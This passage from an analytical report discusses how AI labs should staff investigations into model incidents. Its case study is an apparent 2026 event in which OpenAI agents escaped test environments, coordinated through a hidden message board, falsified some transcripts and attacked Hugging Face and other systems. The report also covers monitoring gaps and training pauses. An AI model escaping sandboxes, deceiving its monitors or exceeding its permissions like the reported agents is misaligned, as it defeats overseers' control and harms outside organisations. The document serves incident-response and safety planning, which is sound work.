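The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes another weakness of central teams, which is that warnings may go there "to be filed rather than acted on". The article argues that putting risk specialists in the teams that build the systems brings their analysis closer to the engineering. OpenAI denies the split, and Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* reports only a single leadership change. Specialists spread across a company can still respond quickly, but only if someone has decided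 beforehand who will bring them together.

A rota also doesn't help if the people on it don't recognise what they are seeing. OpenAI had on-call staff on 27 June. A large lab would probably do best with a permanent core of two or three people who run the exercises and maintain the tools, and a rota of specialists who otherwise stay in their own teams. A small lab may have enough staff only for the rota.

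#### Staff from capability and product work

If the lab borrows investigators from outside safety, most of the lost work is on new capabilities and products. Suppose each borrowed person uses only a quarter of a unit of safety staff's time, for briefing and supervision. If *c* is the safety staff time used per investigator, the formula becomes x = 4 ln(pL/(4c)), and the best number of investigators rises by between five and six. At 8% credibility and L = 500, it rises from nine to fifteen. This assumes that borrowed people are as useful as safety staff, so fifteen is probably too high.

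After the July attack, OpenAI had staff on other work who could be moved to the investigation. Michael Dalton, an infrastructure and security engineer at the company, said it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). But Fortune reported later that month that work on customer-facing products and some other research continued during the two-week training pause. A lab that is short of investigators while its product teams work normally is making a choice about staffing, even if its managers don't describe it that way.

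Borrowing staff from other teams fails when managers use them in place of scarce experts. A product engineer may write an excellent search tool but still not recognise deception in a transcript. Borrowed staff may also return to their old teams as soon as a product deadline approaches.

Borrowing staff makes more sense for long incidents, because the training happens only once. Two days of training take up a fifth of a ten-day loan but only about 3% of a sixty-day one. The lab can avoid some of that delay by training a few engineers in advance and including them in exercises.

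### A rule for adding people in stages

The twenty-person lab could use these omissions to turn the formula into a rule:

| Stage | Who works on the incident | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | The on-call responder pauses the suspect run; one security engineer, one alignment researcher and one evaluation specialist begin work | Review after four hours if harm may still be spreading, or after two working days if it is contained |
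| Credibility or possible loss has risen | Up to nine safety staff, starting with those whose work can wait | Review every two days, moving people from the investigation to the model check as the facts become clearer |
| Nine people are too few | Capability and product staff, and evaluators freed by delaying a release | Managers set a return date for each person |
| Credibility has fallen | One person finishes the record, and the others return to their work | The lab decides separately whether to restart the run |

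Three people is a compromise between the formula and the range of skills an investigation needs. After that, the lab can add about three people each time its estimate of *pL* doubles, until it reaches minimum cover. It shouldn't add people just because the investigation is taking longer than expected, since that is when Brooks's law is most likely to apply.

The review times depend on how quickly the situation could get worse. A first review after two days would have been useless during the July attack, when the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in hours. Four hours might also be too long in a faster incident. If the first responders see agents breaking into another company, they should call for more people without waiting for the review.

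At each review, staff should report what they have examined as well as what they have found. "We found nothing" means little if three people have read twenty transcripts out of a thousand. Someone without a stake in the release date should decide whether to add people to the investigation. Otherwise a manager who wants the model back can keep the team small and then cite its lack of findings.

The model should not restart automatically when investigators return to their ordinary work. A lab may reasonably decide that a doubtful warning no longer justifies three people's time and still keep the run paused until someone has done the model check.

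The reviews need only basic facts, so a lab can decide on staffing before it understands exactly how training produced the behaviour.

On 5 July, this rule would have assigned three people for two working days to investigate the takeover of OpenAI's package server. Those six person-days would have given the company an alignment researcher free to read the saved message board before the restart. The managers at the review would still have had to agree to delay the tests.

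### What if the continuing work has the wrong aim?

An incident can show that a lab has been working on the wrong safety problems. It would then be a mistake to protect that work from interruption, and the formula would overstate what the lab loses by moving people off it.

OpenAI's monitoring partly supports this objection. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding rather than research workloads. OpenAI has also said, slightly differently, that it focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the highest-risk uses. On either account, OpenAI chose what to monitor based on its view of the risks. That choice left out the evaluation behind the attack, so more staff on the same monitoring plan would not have caught the agents.

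If managers find that the continuing work is worth only half as much as they believed, the loss from moving each person is also halved in the formula, and the best number of investigators rises by about three. That increase matters, but it is far from enough to justify moving everyone.

Moving people to the investigation may also be the wrong remedy. If monitors cover the wrong workloads, the monitoring staff need to extend them, and they can't do that while reading transcripts of an attack that has ended. OpenAI similarly changed the focus of some alignment training, and is now doing more to teach models to stop safely when a task is broken, distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and stay within their permissions on long tasks. Many of the methods were in development well before the incident, so the earlier research had not been wasted.

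A lab could handle this with a short meeting at the first review. The leaders of each continuing project would say which of their assumptions the incident had called into question, and managers could then redirect only the affected projects. For example, a project that assumes agents can't communicate with each other would have needed urgent attention in July, while tests for biological risks could have continued unchanged.

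Managers should be slow to make larger changes, because early explanations are often incomplete. OpenAI first understood the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as the work of models that had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. If it had moved all its alignment researchers to security work in the week of 20 July, it would have had fewer people able to discover the misalignment.

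## What happened when staff were moved

OpenAI moved a lot of staff after the Hugging Face attack but has published almost no numbers. It is fairly clear when it stopped and restarted training, but much less clear who did the work and what they would otherwise have been doing.

### OpenAI in August 2026

By early August, many of OpenAI's teams had paused other work to improve prevention, detection and incident response, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026), which drew on the company's Black Hat presentation. On 26 August OpenAI confirmed that it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment. According to the newsletter The Deep View, chief executive Sam Altman told TIME that the slowdown had also shifted a significant amount of computing and a significant number of researchers to alignment research and monitoring.

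In August, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story. This is the only figure made public, and it comes from one unnamed person. The total number of production engineers hasn't been disclosed, so outsiders can't calculate how many moved.

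| Question | What is public | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who moved? | A quarter of production engineers, by one person's account, and an unknown number of researchers | The headcount, and how many people came from existing safety teams |
| For how long? | The moves had begun by August | When people returned to their old work, if they have |
| What was delayed? | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, the largest planned run, and many Astra and cybersecurity workloads | Which products and research projects lost people |
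| What happened to continuing safety work? | Its workloads were first in the queue for the secured systems | Which evaluations or alignment projects finished late |

If the figure is right, OpenAI borrowed engineers from the product side on a large scale. That suited much of the work, which required isolating workloads, removing shared services and cutting back standing permissions. Engineers can divide these jobs among themselves without knowing why a model misbehaved. The effect of moving researchers to alignment and monitoring is harder to assess, because it added safety staff only if they came from capability research rather than from other alignment projects.

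Safety and alignment researchers kept their access to computing because their workloads were put first in the queue, but this didn't protect their time. Researchers can't run an experiment, even one that is ready, while they are reading transcripts of the attack or answering METR's questions.

#### Two causes of one slowdown

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. The company had a second reason to slow down, because on 7 August it determined that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development at that threshold. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

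It is therefore impossible to say how much of the delay the attack caused. But by 6 August the Black Hat talk had taken place and teams were already putting other work aside, so at least some staff moves came before the formal decision on Astra. OpenAI may have had preliminary evidence about the model by then.

#### How long the delays lasted

OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and that the model was built on OpenAI's largest training run to date, with more than 100,000 specialised chips. Axios doesn't say that this was the run OpenAI had held. Six days is very little time to finish such a run and test the result, so the held run may have been for a later model.

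By industry standards, this was a real but short delay. At the briefing where OpenAI explained its pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance, according to Axios. He also wanted to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI.

The second pause came in September. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to halt training hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Training resumed on 1 October. But OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, which would mean it began around 20 September, so training had probably been off for several days before the public heard of it.

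OpenAI used this pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists among the findings escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Agents had done all three in July. Two months of work by an enlarged security staff had evidently not prevented these kinds of attack, although one would expect a much more determined search to find more flaws.

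The incident work also outlasted the pauses. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If each notice took one person two days, including checking the logs and answering questions, the notices alone would have taken 200 person-days, nearly three times the 70 assumed earlier for a whole investigation.

OpenAI noticed and reviewed the September escape within minutes, a great improvement on July. But besides moving staff, it had added far more monitoring, rebuilt its environments and paused training, and no published evidence shows how much of the improvement came from the extra people.

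### Commercial pressure and departures

OpenAI's executives had put the release schedule ahead of two employees' warnings about test monitoring, which gave reason to doubt that the company would give up product work for security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. Other former staff told Reuters that management had seemed more interested in keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than in the security problems they raised, some of them before ChatGPT existed.

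A spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. The critics' accounts mostly describe the years before the attack, and DePue had left before it happened, so they are better at explaining why OpenAI had so much to repair in August than what it did then. If OpenAI did move a quarter of the production engineers, that was a large commitment and is the best evidence that priorities changed. The number still on security work once the next release was due would be better evidence of how long the change lasted.

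Days before OpenAI slowed down, its main rival, Anthropic, argued that the safeguards in a 186-page report made a pause on Anthropic's most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If so, a pause can disrupt a lab's safety staffing but also help the lab keep its safety staff.

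OpenAI had already lost several relevant leaders. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety back into research. Three others had also recently left: Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. They may all have left for reasons unrelated to the attack. But briefing new leaders takes time from people who are also needed to brief new investigators, and OpenAI had to do both that summer.

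### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, about ten days after the company admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but according to The Next Web, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

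Reports differ on whether anyone lost a job. Engadget referred to staff cuts, which OpenAI described as streamlining before it sold shares to the public, while The Next Web wrote that nobody appeared to have been dismissed. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

Critics object that no single team now sees all of a model's risks. The July attack shows why this matters. It combined hacking ability, cooperation between agents and habits learned in training, so someone responsible for cybersecurity risk might have recognised only part of it. OpenAI had also dissolved two earlier safety groups, one for controlling AI much more capable than people and one for preparing for human-level AI. Jan Leike, who led the first until 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". The business site CTech put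 the possible value of the coming share sale at $1 trillion, which gave managers a strong reason to make the company look efficient.

The strongest evidence for putting risk specialists in the teams that build the models is OpenAI's decision, days after the reorganisation, to slow Astra because of its hacking abilities. The Preparedness team had existed to support decisions like this. However, OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision, and the old team may have done much of the analysis behind it.

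One good decision doesn't show which structure is better. The timing is easier to criticise. Responders were still reviewing workloads one by one at the end of July, and reorganising then meant some of them had to find out who now owned each risk. OpenAI could have waited a month or two and kept every advantage of the new arrangement.

### Little to compare at other labs

Frenkel and colleagues reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models got out of testing environments and attacked other systems. In Meta's case, a misconfigured sandbox gave its Spark model internet access, and the model exploited flaws in a connected service. None of the three companies seems to have published how many people it moved in response, or where they came from.

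Without figures from another lab, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's staff moves were unusually large or only unusually visible.

### What other fields have tried

Organisations outside AI have reassigned specialists during emergencies for decades. AI labs can learn a lesson from each of four such organisations, though none faced quite the same problem.

#### Apollo 13: the spare team

On 13 April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, about 56 hours into its flight to the Moon. NASA had four teams of flight controllers, and three were enough to cover the day in eight-hour shifts. Gene Kranz, the flight director on duty, handed over to the next team and took his own team off the rota to plan the return.

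Kranz describes in his memoir, *Failure Is Not an Option* (2000), splitting the problem among three leading controllers. John Aaron took electrical power, Arnold Aldrich the checklists and Bill Peters the lunar module, which the crew was using as a lifeboat. The other teams flew the spacecraft for most of the journey home. According to NASA's history of the mission, controllers wrote the procedure for restarting the command module in three days instead of the usual three months.

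Kranz could take a team off its regular shifts because NASA had more controllers than it needed for minimum cover. That team had been on duty when the tank exploded, so it needed almost no briefing. A lab could do the same by keeping enough trained people to cover monitoring without the first responders, and letting those responders continue working on the problem.

But Kranz knew within about an hour that the emergency was real. The emergency could last only a few days, and the crew splashed down about 87 hours after the explosion. A lab may spend that long deciding whether a warning is true, and its investigation has no fixed end. The engineers who had built the spacecraft shared the controllers' goal, whereas a model's builders may want it back in use sooner than its testers do. A damaged spacecraft also doesn't falsify its readings the way OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts.

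#### Incident command: how many people one leader can direct

In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people in 13 days, and fire agencies that had never worked under a common structure struggled to coordinate. They then developed the Incident Command System, which many American emergency services now use. It limits the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one leader. The current federal guidance, *National Incident Management System* (2017), suggests one supervisor for every five subordinates but allows large departures from that ratio.

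If the twenty-person lab moves nine people, one commander could direct two group leaders, who would each direct three investigators. This gives eight reporting lines, compared with the 36 pairs who might need to talk in a team without any structure. At a larger scale, the number of available leaders becomes a constraint. With five people under each leader, 125 investigators would need 25 group leaders, five more above them and one commander. A company that moves a large share of its engineers to security therefore needs to have trained many people to lead them.

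The extra layers could do harm in an AI investigation. A fire commander often needs to hear little more than that a road is clear or a crew is tired. But the important fact about a model may be a strange note in one transcript that nobody understands yet, and each leader who summarises the transcript for the next might leave it out. In July, OpenAI's leaders apparently didn't know about the message board that their own staff had found.

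Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, studied how urban search and rescue teams used the Incident Command System in nine disasters. They found that it worked best when the responders already belonged to a community and the demands were routine for them. Neither condition holds when researchers and security engineers who rarely work together handle a first-of-its-kind attack by AI agents. Regular joint exercises would help them form a community.

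#### Google: a ceiling on operational work

Google's site reliability engineers keep its services running and write software that makes them run with less human attention. Operations work, such as answering alerts, handling tickets and doing manual tasks, can easily leave too little time for writing software, so *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) limits it to 50% of the engineers' time. When a team exceeds that limit, managers can send tickets back to the product's developers or put those developers on call until the load falls.

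The ceiling protects long-term work from a series of emergencies that each seem to justify interrupting it. It also gives developers a reason to build services that fail less often. A lab could apply the same principle by requiring research teams whose runs cause repeated alarms to supply some of the responders.

A lab would need to count each person's time on incidents separately. If four incidents a year each occupied the same nine people for 30 working days, those nine would spend 120 of their 250 working days on incidents, or 48%. The average across all twenty safety staff would be only about 22%, which would hide the load on those nine. Google's surveys found a similar spread. Its engineers spent an average of about 33% of their time on repetitive manual work, but some reported 80%.

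Google can enforce its ceiling partly because it decides in advance how much each service may fail. A service that has to work 99.99% of the time can fail for about 53 minutes a year, and engineers can leave small faults alone while the total stays below that. A lab can't accept a set number of break-ins by its models each year. Sending work back to the developers is also riskier at a lab, because they would be investigating a model they want to use. No lab should have sent investigators home when they reached a quota in the week of 20 July.

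#### Hospitals: the work that stopped

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals moved staff into intensive care, and researchers counted some of what happened to other patients. Kursumovic, Cook and colleagues (2021) surveyed the UK's public hospitals three times between October 2020 and January 2021 for *The impact of COVID-19 on anaesthesia and critical care services in the UK*. Anaesthetists were an obvious choice to move because they already knew how to manage ventilators and unconscious patients.

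| Survey period | Anaesthesia staff unavailable for their usual work | Operating theatres closed | Surgical activity lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First two surveys, late 2020 | About one in eight | About one in five | About a quarter |
| January 2021 | Almost a third | 42% | More than half |

By January, redeployed anaesthesia staff had increased the critical care workforce by 125%. But in both periods, surgery fell by a larger percentage than anaesthesia staffing did, and in January the losses spread to cancer and emergency operations.

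One likely reason is that surgery depends on complete teams. If the anaesthetist is in intensive care, the surgeon and the theatre nurses can't operate either. Safety work at a lab can have the same weakness. If only one person can repair the software that runs an evaluation, moving that person may stop the work of five others. In the staffing formula, each person moved means the loss of one unit of other safety work. If the actual loss is two units, the best number to move at 8% credibility and L = 500 falls from nine to about six.

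The surveys don't isolate the effect of redeployment. Illness also kept staff away, and hospitals were short of space and had to control infection. However, the researchers found that staff were the tightest constraint throughout. Only about half to two-thirds of hospitals replied, and the hardest-pressed ones replied less often, so the real losses may have been larger.

In a second study, the CovidSurg Collaborative (2021), an international network of surgeons, followed about 20,000 patients awaiting planned cancer surgery in 61 countries. After a median of 23 weeks, 10% had not had their operation. The share was 0.6% under light restrictions and 15% under full lockdowns. Lockdowns coincided with high infection rates, crowded wards and redeployed staff, so we can't attribute the difference to any one of these.

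Hospitals at least knew what they had postponed, because patients whose operations were cancelled stayed on a waiting list. A lab that stops an alignment project can't know what it would have discovered. It may also struggle to find people whose skills transfer as easily as an anaesthetist's.

### Measured effects and accounts of practice

| Case | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Company statements and press reports. The lengths of the pauses are known; nobody has published a measurement of what the staff moves achieved or displaced. |
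| Apollo 13 | An account of practice. It was one success, with no similar emergency handled differently. |
| Incident command | A rule based on experience. The study of nine disasters is field research on the whole system and doesn't test the ratio of one to five. |
| Google | A rule of practice, with survey figures on how engineers spend their time. The figures don't show that the ceiling makes services more reliable. |
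| Hospitals | Measured losses of other care while staff were redeployed. The share caused by redeployment alone is uncertain. |

Only the hospital studies measured what happened to the work left behind, but a lab could easily collect similar figures. For every person it moves, it could record the task they left, the date they returned and any evaluation or experiment that finished late. It could also compare how long staff took to answer ordinary alerts before and during the incident. OpenAI probably has most of these records already, since it has paused twice and knows which workloads it held back.
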